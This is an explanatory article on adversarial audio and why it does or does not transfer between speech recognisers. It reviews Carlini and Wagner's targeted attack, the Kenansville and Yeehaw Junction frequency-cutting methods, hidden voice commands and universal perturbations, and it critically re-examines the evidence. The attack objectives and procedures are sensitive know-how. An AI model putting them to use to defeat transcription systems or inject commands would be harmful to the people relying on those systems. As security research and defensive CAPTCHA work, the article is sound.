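# When adversarial audio transfers between speech models

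## How speech recognisers work and what counts as transfer

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text for voice assistants, dictation programs and call-transcription services. Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has altered so that a recogniser produces the wrong words, while people still understand the speech or barely notice the change. The alteration, usually a faint added signal, is called the perturbation.

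Someone who wants to fool a commercial speech recogniser can seldom inspect its internals. They usually make the audio on a model they can inspect, the proxy model, and then try it on the model of interest, the target model. If the audio works on the target too, the attack transfers. Altered images transfer readily between image classifiers, even ones of very different design, and Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) write in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, that most attacks on images rely on this property. In contrast, audio made to force a chosen sentence out of one speech recogniser has mostly failed on others. To explain and judge the published exceptions, one has to know which parts two recognisers can have in common and what each paper counts as a success.

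### From sound to features

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, commonly 16,000 for each second. Many recognisers first clean the recording, using a voice-activity detector to pick out the stretches that contain speech and a low-pass filter to remove high frequencies. The filter removes little of the speech, since most of the frequencies in human speech lie between 300 and 3,000 Hz, according to *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019).

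The software then cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, typically about 20 milliseconds long, and computes a set of features from each. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, according to *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task Downstream Speech Applications* (2023).

The classic features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), which take four steps to compute. A discrete Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is within the frame. A bank of filters then pools neighbouring frequencies along the mel scale, which imitates the ear. A frequency of $f$ hertz corresponds to

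$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

mel, so the step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mel and the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz only about 24. Low frequencies therefore get much finer treatment than high ones. The third step takes logarithms, because people perceive loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. Finally a discrete cosine transform condenses the result into a short list of coefficients and drops the rest.

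Stopping after the third step gives a log-mel spectrogram, which Whisper takes as input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, explain that the cosine transform fell out of favour because neural networks can handle correlated inputs, whereas older statistical models needed the transform to remove correlations among the features. Other systems use no hand-designed features. For example, wav2vec 2.0, which was first trained on unlabelled speech, feeds the raw waveform into convolutional layers, which are stacks of small filters learned during training. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, list several related models with almost the same architecture, including HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM.

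These first stages are the recogniser's front end. Hand-designed features discard much of the signal, so many different waveforms can produce nearly the same features. Signal-processing attacks target this part of the system and require no knowledge of the network behind it.

### From features to text

The features go into a neural network. Older recognisers mostly use a recurrent network, which passes information from each frame to the next. Newer ones mostly use a Transformer, in which every frame can use information directly from every other frame. How the network's output becomes text also matters for attacks.

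A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model scores every character at every time step. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks one such model, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which scores the letters a to z, the space and a special "blank" symbol fifty times a second. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks turns the resulting string into words. With a dash for the blank, "hh-e-l-ll-o" becomes "hello", but "hheelloo" becomes "helo" because no blank separates the two l's.

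Many strings therefore lead to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over all of them:

$$\Pr(p\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(p)}\;\prod_{i} f(x)^{i}_{\pi_i}$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $\Pi(p)$ is the set of strings that reduce to $p$, and $f(x)^{i}_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network assigns to character $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. Training minimises the CTC loss, which is the negative logarithm of this sum. To produce a transcript, a greedy decoder takes the most probable character in each frame, while a beam search keeps several candidates and compares them.

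Given the audio, a CTC model scores each frame without regard to the characters it has already emitted. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, call this independence its main weakness, because such a model does not pick up the regularities of language and often needs a separate language model beside it. An encoder-decoder model has one built in. The encoder turns the features into an internal representation $h$, and the decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives Whisper's distribution over the next token as

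$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, h,\, c)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $c$ is a short run of prompt tokens, which among other things set the task, such as transcription or translation. Whisper's training data came to 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web. There is also an intermediate design, the transducer, which is common in live transcription and combines frame-by-frame output with a small internal language model.

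The two main designs are hard to attack for different reasons. To fool a CTC model, an attacker must make the chosen characters score highest in frame after frame, and a few failures can spoil the sentence. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a damaged stretch of sound, as *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out. The same paper lists two other differences between Whisper and models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper takes log-mel features as input and is trained on transcribed speech, while the other models take the raw waveform and are pretrained on unlabelled speech (self-supervised pretraining).

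### Making adversarial audio

A targeted attack tries to make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attacker succeeds with any other transcript, such as "clock", while a targeted attacker might need "open". Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording, but a universal perturbation is one fixed signal meant to work on many recordings.

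The basic method is a search by gradient descent. Olivier and colleagues use a slightly simplified form of Carlini and Wagner's objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, the proxy model is $f$, and $t$ is the attacker's sentence. The loss $L$ is large when the proxy gives $t$ a low probability, so minimising it pulls the transcript towards $t$. For a CTC model, $L$ is the CTC loss. The term $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ is the perturbation's energy, and the constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation quiet and producing $t$. The constraint prevents any audio sample from changing by more than $\varepsilon$.

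At each step, the attacker computes how a small change in each sample of $\delta$ would affect the total, moves $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Carlini and Wagner extended the computation back through the MFCC stage so that they could alter the waveform directly. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces $t$ with the correct sentence and reverses the sign of the loss. For a universal perturbation, the attacker optimises one $\delta$ over a whole set of recordings.

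This works extremely well with full access to the model. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings with ten target phrases each and obtained the exact phrase every time, with a perturbation that was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech. But the objective doesn't include the target model, so the search can settle on a perturbation that relies on quirks of the proxy that no other recogniser has. How much it does so depends partly on the details of the procedure. Carlini and Wagner lower the limit $\varepsilon$ after each success to find the quietest perturbation that still works. Olivier and colleagues keep $\varepsilon$ fixed, run the search for a set number of steps, and report that this greatly improves transfer.

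### Measuring success and loudness

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). It compares the output with a reference sentence of $N$ words and counts substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$):

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Since nothing limits the number of insertions, the WER can exceed 100%. Olivier and colleagues derive two success rates from it, with $t$ again the attacker's sentence and $y$ the true one:

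$$\text{targeted success}=\max\big(1-\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta),\,t),\;0\big)$$

$$\text{untargeted success}=\min\big(\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta),\,y),\;1\big)$$

Suppose the speaker says "we had lunch at noon", the attacker wants the recogniser to output "please open the front door", and it outputs "please open a front". The output differs from the attacker's five-word target by one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("door"), so the WER is 40% and the targeted success is 60%. Every word of the true sentence is wrong or missing in the output, so the untargeted success is 100%.

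Many papers are stricter. Carlini and Wagner accept only an exact match with the target phrase, as do Abdullah and colleagues in the transfer experiments of their 2020 survey. The example above would score zero by that standard. Because papers use different standards, their transfer rates can't be compared directly. Olivier and colleagues estimate that two unrelated sentences already agree on about 15 to 20% of their characters, so only a character-level rate above 20% indicates even partial success. Untargeted rates include the errors that the recogniser makes on clean speech.

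For loudness the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

At an SNR of 30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the speech's energy and about one thirty-second of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner's decibel figures are not SNRs, because they compare the loudest points of the two signals. Neither measure is enough to tell whether a listener will notice the perturbation, so some teams also run listening tests. In one test reported in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), people judged 86% of the pairs of clean and adversarial clips to be indistinguishable.

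### Why targeted attacks rarely transfer

The main evidence comes from the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, changing only the random seed. From 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, they made 17,243 adversarial files with Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at eleven phrases such as "open the door". None of the files produced its phrase on another copy, even among the ten most probable transcripts. Nine more models with identical seeds gave the same result, which the team attributed to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training. A second attack method also produced no transfers from 239,968 files, by the paper's count. Some transfer appeared only when the target sentence was nearly identical to the correct transcript, being the second or third choice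 of the model used to make the file. The rate was 6.5% with quiet perturbations and 40% with loud ones for the second choice, and 3% and 31% for the third.

Two years later, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the causes. On DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at 0% whichever component they removed, so they switched to a toy recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, which used a simple recurrent network and had about 250,000 parameters. They trained five identical copies, set no hard limit on the loudness of the perturbation, and changed one thing at a time.

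| Version of the toy recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42% |
| Learned layers in place of MFCC | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip in place of a character sequence | 99% |
| Images of digits in place of speech | 19% |
| 30 words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four numbers in place of one | 4% |

MFCC features, recurrence and a large space of possible outputs thus hinder transfer, and the size of the output space probably matters most in practice. When the same team trained full-size recognisers without a recurrent network, again on LibriSpeech, none of the adversarial files transferred. The team predicted that real systems would stay resistant, since an accurate recogniser needs the features that block transfer. That prediction was uncertain because it might not hold for newer models. *Recent improvements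 of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) observed that most attack research still tested the same few baselines, such as DeepSpeech2, while the field had moved on to Transformers and self-supervision. Poor transfer has nevertheless remained a default assumption, and *Hearing the Unspoken* still cites the finding in 2026 for targeted attacks.

Chen and colleagues disputed this in 2021. They argued that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more than the similarity of the models, and that the earlier files had failed because they fitted DeepSpeech too closely. They made their own files on one version of DeepSpeech, using two-second song clips as the carrier and including a noise model in the search to make the perturbations more robust. They then tested the files on two later versions and on Microsoft's speech service. Five of ten phrases transferred. Model similarity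 alone is hard to reconcile with the pattern, since "turn off the light" failed on both later versions of DeepSpeech, yet 87 of 92 files succeeded through Microsoft's programming interface. The perturbations were loud, with SNRs of roughly 4 to 12 dB, which means they carried between 6 and 41% of the energy of the song. The scoring was also generous, since a phrase counted if it appeared anywhere among the five or ten most likely transcripts. Generous scoring cannot explain the whole difference from the earlier results, because Abdullah and colleagues had also searched the top ten and found nothing. Loudness and the noise model are likelier reasons, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

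Most explanations of the exceptions involve something that the proxy and target have in common. Abdullah and colleagues (2019) point to the front end, which they describe as quite similar across systems even where the models behind it differ. Another explanation, which fits universal perturbations best, is that recognisers have weaknesses that hardly depend on the input, so a signal that disrupts many recordings may also disrupt many models. Olivier and colleagues argue that self-supervised pretraining leads separately trained models to learn features that overlap enough for a targeted perturbation to transfer.

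## Changes people barely notice but recognisers mishear

People can understand every word of a recording without its faintest parts. A recogniser computes its features from everything that passes its first filters, including the faint parts, and can learn to use any of this sound that helps tell words apart. Abdullah and colleagues based their 2019 attack on the hypothesis that recognisers depend on components of speech that people do not need. If that is right, and if most recognisers process sound in much the same way before it reaches the network, deleting those components should cause errors in many recognisers, whatever network each uses.

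In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues gave a reason to expect changes that people barely notice to transfer between speech models in particular. Image classifiers almost always take in raw pixels, whereas speech features usually come from formulas that engineers wrote by hand and refined over decades, so two companies can train very different networks on features computed with the same Fourier transform.

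The attack is also untargeted, which makes transfer much easier because two recognisers both count as fooled even if their wrong transcripts differ. The fact that targeted attacks almost never transfer is therefore not evidence against this explanation.

### The Kenansville method

The attack takes its name from Kenansville, a town in central Florida that came out as the transcript of the words "no evil". It begins by splitting the recording into components. One version uses the discrete Fourier transform,

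$$f_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

where $x_n$ are the audio samples and the size of $f_k$ measures how strongly the $k$-th frequency is present. The attacker sets every $f_k$ whose size falls below a threshold to zero and transforms the rest back into sound.

Suppose a sound has four components with magnitudes 100, 40, 5 and 2. A threshold of 10 removes the two smallest. Energy is proportional to the square of magnitude, so the sound loses only 29 of its 11,629 units of energy, or about 0.25%. This makes the change 26 decibels quieter than the original sound.

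The other version uses singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which finds recurring shapes in the recording's own waveform and ranks them by how much of the signal each accounts for. The attacker drops the lowest-ranked shapes, which is the same operation engineers use to remove noise. Each shape mixes several frequencies, so dropping one seldom removes any frequency completely.

The attacker then searches for the smallest cut that causes a wrong transcript, raising the threshold if the recogniser still gives the right transcript and lowering it if not. Each step halves the remaining range, so 15 queries are enough. Abdullah and colleagues had in mind dissidents whose phone calls a government transcribes automatically, which links the method to later perturbations made to protect privacy.

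### Results on the recognisers of 2019

The main test used recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and five recognisers: Google's service for clean speech, Google's service for phone calls, Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech-1, and CMU Sphinx, an older system built mostly on statistical methods. Abdullah and colleagues measured distortion as the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the original and altered samples. They set the limit for intelligible speech at the average MSE that the GSM codec, used in second-generation mobile networks, adds to a call. Within that limit, all five recognisers failed on at least 85% of the words. With SSA, every recogniser failed on at least half the words by the time the MSE reached 0.01. The team listened to the audio themselves and noticed no drop in quality at that level.

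As a control, the team added white noise to 100 recordings of single words. Google's service failed on only 35% of them, although the sound quality fell to 1.06 on a standard scale from 1 (bad) to 5. Removing faint components damaged the transcripts more than the noise did, but damaged the sound much less.

The team also altered single speech sounds in 240 recorded sentences. With the Fourier version, vowels were the most vulnerable sounds on every recogniser and generally needed the smallest cuts. Vowels are common and have strong resonances, called formants, in a regular pattern, so the networks may have fitted that pattern too closely. With the SSA version, vowels were not especially vulnerable. According to the team, this is because many recognisers compute a Fourier transform themselves, so a Fourier cut changes their features directly, while an SSA cut spreads over many frequencies.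 The difference gives some support to the front-end explanation, because it suggests that which sounds are vulnerable depends on how the cut relates to the features.

Altering one vowel or consonant often changed how the rest of the sentence was transcribed. When the team removed half the components from a single stretch of about 31 milliseconds, Wit transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". The team measured this effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two transcripts contain the same words and 0 when they share none. The average was 0.78 for Google's clean-speech service and 0.36 for Wit. DeepSpeech-1, which uses MFCC features, scored 0.4, and DeepSpeech-2, which learns convolutional filters on top of spectrograms, scored 0.7. The team suspects that the different features explain this gap, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

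The same alterations also misled a Microsoft service that identifies speakers. Such a system outputs a name instead of a transcript, but its early stages closely resemble a speech recogniser's. If the weakness lies in those stages, the alterations would be expected to work on both kinds of system.

To find where the damage arises, the team ran original words $x$ and altered words $x^*$ through DeepSpeech-2 and computed the relative change in the activations $h^l$ of each layer $l$:

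$$\Delta h^l=\frac{\lVert h^l(x)-h^l(x^*)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^l(x)\rVert_2}$$

The change was greatest in the convolutional layers near the input. It shrank in the recurrent layers, which can use neighbouring sounds to compensate for a damaged frame, but it still altered the output. The team concluded that the convolutional layers, which extract features as MFCC does in other systems, are the main source of the weakness. The pattern is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a harmless change of the same size might also be largest in the early layers and fade later. Only a comparison with such changes would settle the question.

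Finally, the team sent successful samples through AT&T's mobile network to an iPhone and gave the received audio to the recognisers again. Overall, the recognisers still misheard samples made with the Fourier version more often than those made with SSA, because the network's compression tends to erase SSA's finer changes. Results varied between recognisers. The network itself may have caused some of the errors, since compression and lost packets cause errors on clean speech too.

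### How good is the evidence for transfer?

The figures most relevant to transfer come from the SSA version. Each row shows the recogniser the team used to make the samples, and each column shows the recogniser the samples were meant to fool.

| Made on | Google (phone) | Google (clean) | Wit | Sphinx | DeepSpeech-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (phone) | – | 78% | 83% | 42% | 87% |
| Google (clean) | 13% | – | 65% | 22% | 70% |
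| Wit | 6% | 10% | – | 14% | 52% |
| Sphinx | 21% | 74% | 81% | – | 80% |
| DeepSpeech-1 | 3% | 7% | 31% | 12% | – |

These look like success rates, but Abdullah and colleagues did not obtain them by playing the samples to the targets. They took the average distortion needed to fool the target $g$ as a measure of how hard that target is, and counted the samples made on the proxy $f$ that reached it:

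$$P(f\to g)=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_f:\ \mathrm{MSE}(x)\ge\overline{\mathrm{MSE}}_g\}\big|}{n}$$

Here $X_f$ is the set of $n$ successful samples made on the proxy.

A toy example shows how far this can stray from the true rate. Each number below is the distortion, in arbitrary units, at which a target starts to fail on a word.

| Word | Sample made on the proxy | Needed for target A | Needed for target B |
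|---|---|---|---|
| about | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| people | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| water | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| number | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both targets have an average of 5, and two of the four samples reach it, so the formula gives 50% for each. All four samples fool target A, so its actual rate is 100%. Only "number" fools target B, so its actual rate is 25%.

Target A behaves exactly like the proxy. In the equivalent case, where the proxy and target are the same system, the paper reports 100%, which is the true rate but not what the formula would normally give. The estimate can be too low as well as too high. The formula also builds in one of the paper's main findings, that samples made on a hard model transfer to weaker ones. A hard model is defined as one whose samples carry more distortion, so more of them will exceed the average distortion for a weaker model.

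Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues report a direct test in *Attacks as Defenses* (2022), a later paper from the same group. They altered 1,000 audiobook recordings to fool DeepSpeech and sent them to the services of Google, IBM and Wit.ai. They then counted the edits needed to turn the phonetic spelling of each transcript into that of the correct one. Kenansville averaged between 48 and 50 edits on all three services. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged about 3 on Google, 6 on IBM and 24 on Wit.ai, and a second gradient-based attack averaged between 14 and 25.

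Kenansville audio therefore damages transcripts on systems not used to make it, even with DeepSpeech as the proxy, for which the 2019 formula had predicted the lowest rates. It is less certain how much better it transfers than the other attacks, because edit counts are not success rates and we cannot tell from them which method would do more damage at equal loudness.

### What listeners made of it

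The claim that people are unaffected rests mainly on a study with 61 participants. Abdullah and colleagues played each of them a one-minute conversation over the phone, with some parts altered, and asked for a transcript. Mean accuracy was 0.98 on the unaltered parts and 0.90 on the altered ones ($p=0.024$). The team reported no significant difference because they had set the threshold at 0.01 when planning the study. By the more common threshold of 0.05, the alteration made the speech harder to understand.

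The paper's accuracy table shows a much smaller gap between altered and unaltered speech than its text does. The table lists 56 of 61 transcripts as correct for an altered male voice and 61 of 61 for an altered female voice, against 60 of 61 for each voice unaltered. Pooled, accuracy is 95.9% for altered speech and 98.4% for unaltered speech. The reported test statistic, $t(60)=-2.315$, is exactly what would result if five people got the unaltered part right and the altered part wrong, and nobody did the reverse. On that reading, the 95% confidence interval for the loss in accuracy runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points.

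Most people could still follow the speech, but the study can't rule out a real loss of comprehension. It also tested whether people understood the words, which they can do even when a recording sounds odd. The GSM limit can't replace a better listening test. In 2022, Abdullah and colleagues themselves called this kind of distortion measure a poor guide to what people can understand.

### Yeehaw Junction and the effect of added noise

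The 2022 paper uses the attack defensively. Audio CAPTCHAs are meant to keep automated programs out of websites by having visitors type a few spoken words or digits, but those programs can now pass the audio to a commercial recogniser. The team wanted audio that people could transcribe but recognisers could not, even if the program's owner knew the method and altered the audio before submitting it.

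Kenansville did not meet that requirement, because adding faint random noise undid much of its effect. Without added noise, the attack made Google's service fail on more than 90% of the samples within the GSM distortion limit. When the opponent could try 230 noisy versions of each sample, the service produced a useful transcript for about half of the samples. This was a severe test, since one useful transcript among the 230 counted as a win for the opponent. The pattern was similar on IBM's and Microsoft's services, but not on Wit.ai.

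Random noise can restore the transcript even though it contains no information about the speech. Kenansville therefore cannot work only by removing information in the quiet components that recognisers need, which was the 2019 explanation. In 2022 Abdullah and colleagues argued instead that natural recordings never contain completely empty frequencies, so recognisers are not trained on them, and that filling the gaps with anything makes the audio resemble the training data again.

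A tiny gap may matter so much because the features described in the previous section use the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Suppose a loud band has an energy of 1 and a quiet band has an energy of a thousandth, and the software raises any energy below a ten-billionth to that value to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Emptying the quiet band then lowers its feature from −3 to −10 on a base-10 scale, but removes only about a thousandth of the sound's energy. Adding a little noise brings the feature most of the way back.

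Both accounts may be partly right, since the noise restored only some of the transcripts. If recognisers need the quiet components, their shared weakness lies in what they have learned to use. But if the gaps are merely unfamiliar, the weakness comes from what their training recordings have in common, and suitable training might repair it. Google's phone service, trained on call audio, resisted Kenansville better than the clean-speech service, as one would expect if unfamiliarity is the problem.

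The replacement, called Yeehaw Junction, works in three steps. The first, decimation, sets weak frequencies to zero, as Kenansville does. The second, clipping, caps the strong ones, which flattens tall peaks in the spectrum. People identify a vowel largely by the frequencies of its formants. The first two formants of the vowel in "hat" are at about 585 and 1,710 Hz, and clipping leaves them there but flattens the shape that recognisers use. The third step adds noise before each query, so that the search accepts only audio that works despite noise. Noise cannot rebuild a flattened peak, although it can fill an empty frequency.

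Yeehaw Junction also has a stricter goal than Kenansville, which counts any wrong transcript as a success. A program could still recover the digit 2 from "too", so Yeehaw Junction searches for the mildest clipping that makes the recogniser return an empty transcript. The team made samples on each of four commercial services and sent them to the other three, so these transfer rates are direct measurements.

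| Made on | Azure | Google | IBM | Wit.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | – | 93% | 97% | 81% |
| Google | 54% | – | 96% | 76% |
| IBM | 31% | 82% | – | 64% |
| Wit.ai | 43% | 76% | 97% | – |

Microsoft's Azure needed the strongest clipping. Samples made on it transferred best, and samples made elsewhere transferred worst to it. The test therefore showed the pattern that the 2019 formula had assumed. Even the lowest rate, 31%, is far above what targeted attacks have achieved between unrelated recognisers. However, the 560 clips contained only single words, letters and digits, so the recognisers had no surrounding sentence to help them.

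People also noticed the changes in this audio. In one study, 201 participants transcribed phrases of three or four words. They made an average of 1.21 word errors on clips made with Yeehaw Junction, or about a third of the phrase, and 1.50 on clips from Google's reCAPTCHA. The new method therefore compares well with existing CAPTCHAs, but those are themselves hard to understand. Clips made with Kenansville, once strengthened to withstand added noise, produced 3.09 errors, and more than half the participants left their transcripts of them blank. No audio in these tests combined high transfer, resistance to noise and speech that is easy to follow.

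The team also trained small recognisers on 72,800 Yeehaw Junction clips. The best identified about 51% of the clips, choosing from 56 words, letters and digits, so familiarity helped a good deal. At that accuracy, a program would solve a six-part CAPTCHA about 1.8% of the time, which is above the 1% at which the paper counts a CAPTCHA as broken. A stronger cut lowered the solve rate to about 0.5%.

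### Commands that sound like noise

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes the opposite kind of attack, which distorts a spoken command until people take it for noise but recognisers still transcribe it. According to the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, the attack worked on 12 speech and speaker recognition systems, including older statistical ones. It needed about ten queries and a few seconds per sample, whereas an older attack of the same kind had needed 32 hours. It worked both as a file and through a loudspeaker about a foot away.

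The method works because hand-designed features discard much of the information in the audio. MFCC features, for example, record the strength of each frequency within a frame but not its phase, the wave's position in its cycle. Two waveforms that differ only in phase can look and sound different but have the same features. If an attacker distorts only properties that the features ignore, the network gets nearly the same input as from the original audio. According to the survey, training on such samples is then of little use as a defence, because the network cannot distinguish them from ordinary speech.

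This attack is better evidence for a shared front end than Kenansville is. The survey classes it as targeted, yet it transfers, unlike the targeted attacks of the previous section. The target sentence is one that somebody spoke, and every competent recogniser has learned to produce it from the features of that speech, so the attacker only has to preserve those features. Carlini and Wagner's method has to make a network produce a sentence that nobody said, which depends on the details of that network.

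However, this argument applies only to recognisers whose features discard the same information. The learned filters of a model such as wav2vec 2.0 do not necessarily discard what MFCC discards.

### Kenansville on later recognisers

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (*DistriBlock*, 2023) tested Kenansville on newer recogniser designs while developing a detector for adversarial audio. They removed the weakest frequencies up to a fixed share of the recording's energy, rather than searching for the best cut for each recording. They used three settings: mild (about 0.3%), medium (3%) and strong (10%). Their recognisers included two based on wav2vec 2.0, two Transformers, and three encoder-decoder models with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. For comparison, they measured errors on recordings with ordinary background noise. The table gives word error rates on 100 recordings.

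| Recogniser | Clean | Mild cut | Medium cut | Strong cut | Background noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 5% | 7% | 21% | 50% | 8% |
| LSTM with language model, English | 4% | 5% | 20% | 49% | 6% |
| Transformer, English | 3% | 4% | 14% | 41% | 12% |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 5% | 8% | 44% | 74% | 7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 4% | 5% | 22% | 62% | 8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 9% | 11% | 27% | 49% | 16% |
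| LSTM, Italian | 16% | 21% | 46% | 73% | 32% |

Pizarro and colleagues consider only the strong cut a real threat, and they describe the audio from all the untargeted attacks they tried, including Kenansville, as noisy enough for people to notice easily. The mild cut, which is the hardest for people to notice, had almost no effect on most of these models, whereas failure rates in the 2019 test were 85% or more. This could be because the 2019 test tuned the cut to each word and recogniser, used isolated words instead of sentences, and counted each word as simply right or wrong.

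The weakness remains, though. The medium cut changed the audio less than the background noise did, measured by the average signal-to-noise ratio over short segments, but it caused more errors on all seven recognisers and six times as many on the Mandarin Transformer. The training data probably included more noisy audio than audio with missing frequencies, which would again fit the explanation based on unfamiliar audio.

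The test is also evidence about transfer, although it used no proxy model. The cut did not depend on the recogniser, so all three English models received the same altered files, and the strong cut raised the error rate to between 41 and 50% on each. This result fits the explanation that different designs share weaknesses.

The wav2vec 2.0 results count against the narrower claim that the common weakness lies in hand-designed features. Those models use no hand-designed features, and the strong cut still raised their error rates to 49% and 62%. Under the medium cut, wav2vec 2.0 made half as many errors as the Transformer on the same Mandarin recordings. This could be due to its learned filters, its pretraining on unlabelled speech, or some other difference between the two systems.

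## One perturbation for many recordings and several models

Kenansville and Yeehaw Junction search for the right cut separately for each recording. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one signal in advance and adds it to any speech, which makes the method fast enough for live use. *TransferBreaker* (2026) points out that universal attacks trade some effectiveness on each recording for this reusability.

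An adversarial perturbation may work on many recordings (universality), on many models (transfer), or both. The two properties are easy to confuse, partly because some researchers also say that an attack "transfers" when it works on a new data set. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) compare eleven attacks, including their own, and list the two properties separately. They credit four attacks with universality and four with transfer, but only two with both.

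There is still a good argument that a perturbation that works on many recordings should also work on several models. A perturbation made for one recording can exploit a peculiarity of that recording, such as a word that the proxy model only just gets right. A universal perturbation has to push most recordings towards an error, so it must exploit something regular in how the model responds to speech. Models that learn the same task from similar speech may well acquire the same regularities. Research on images offers some support, because universal perturbations made on one image classifier, VGG-16, also fooled another, GoogLeNet.

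The weak point of the argument shows in what the attacker minimises. For $m$ recordings $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a target sentence $t$, this is the average loss

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Each term in the average uses a different recording but the same model $f$. The average therefore penalises dependence on one recording, but it doesn't penalise dependence on one model, and neither does the objective for a single recording. We can only find out by experiment whether the search tends to find quirks of the proxy or weaknesses that other recognisers share.

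### Building the perturbation

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues adapted a procedure from image research. They start with a silent perturbation $v$ and go through a set of recordings one at a time. If $v$ already fools the model on a recording, they move on. Otherwise they look for the smallest addition $r$ that makes $v + r$ fool the model, add it to $v$, and clip any sample of the result that exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$. They repeat the pass through the set until $v$ fools the model on a large enough share of separate validation recordings.

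Suppose one sample of $v$ starts at 0 and its limit is 200. The first recording needs an addition of 120, so the sample becomes 120. The model already gets the second recording wrong, so the sample stays at 120. The third recording needs another 130, which would bring the sample to 250, but clipping reduces it to 200. One pass is rarely enough, because the model may now get the third recording right, and the additions made for that recording may have spoiled the effect on the first.

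To find $r$, the team minimises

$$J(r)=c\,\lVert r\rVert_2^2-\mathrm{CTC}\big(f(x_i+v+r),\,C(x_i)\big)$$

where $C(x_i)$ is the model's own transcript of the clean recording. The minus sign before the CTC loss drives the output away from that transcript. Each step moves every sample by a fixed amount in whichever direction lowers $J$.

The model was Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and the recordings were 5,000 clips from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers. The finished perturbation lasts about nine seconds. The team cuts it short for shorter recordings and pads it with silence for longer ones.

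### From DeepSpeech to WaveNet

Neekhara and colleagues count an attack as successful when the character error rate (CER) between the model's transcripts of the clean and perturbed audio exceeds 50%, meaning that turning the first into the second takes edits to more than half the characters in the first. Errors the model already makes on clean speech therefore do not count, which makes this measure fairer than untargeted success rates that include them.

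They then added the same perturbation to the same unseen recordings and tested them on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network originally designed to generate speech. The loudness figures below compare peaks, as Carlini and Wagner's do.

| Limit on each sample | Relative loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet | Mean CER on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 27% | 37% |
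| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 31% | 40% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 42% | 47% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 63% | 60% |

The perturbation badly damaged between a quarter and nearly two thirds of WaveNet's transcripts, so something evidently carries over. It is harder to say whether the optimised pattern caused the damage or any noise of that loudness would have. Random noise held to the same limit was much less effective on DeepSpeech, but the team reports no such comparison for WaveNet. If random noise at the lowest level made WaveNet fail on, say, 20% of recordings, the pattern itself would account for only 7 percentage points of the 27% failure rate at that level.

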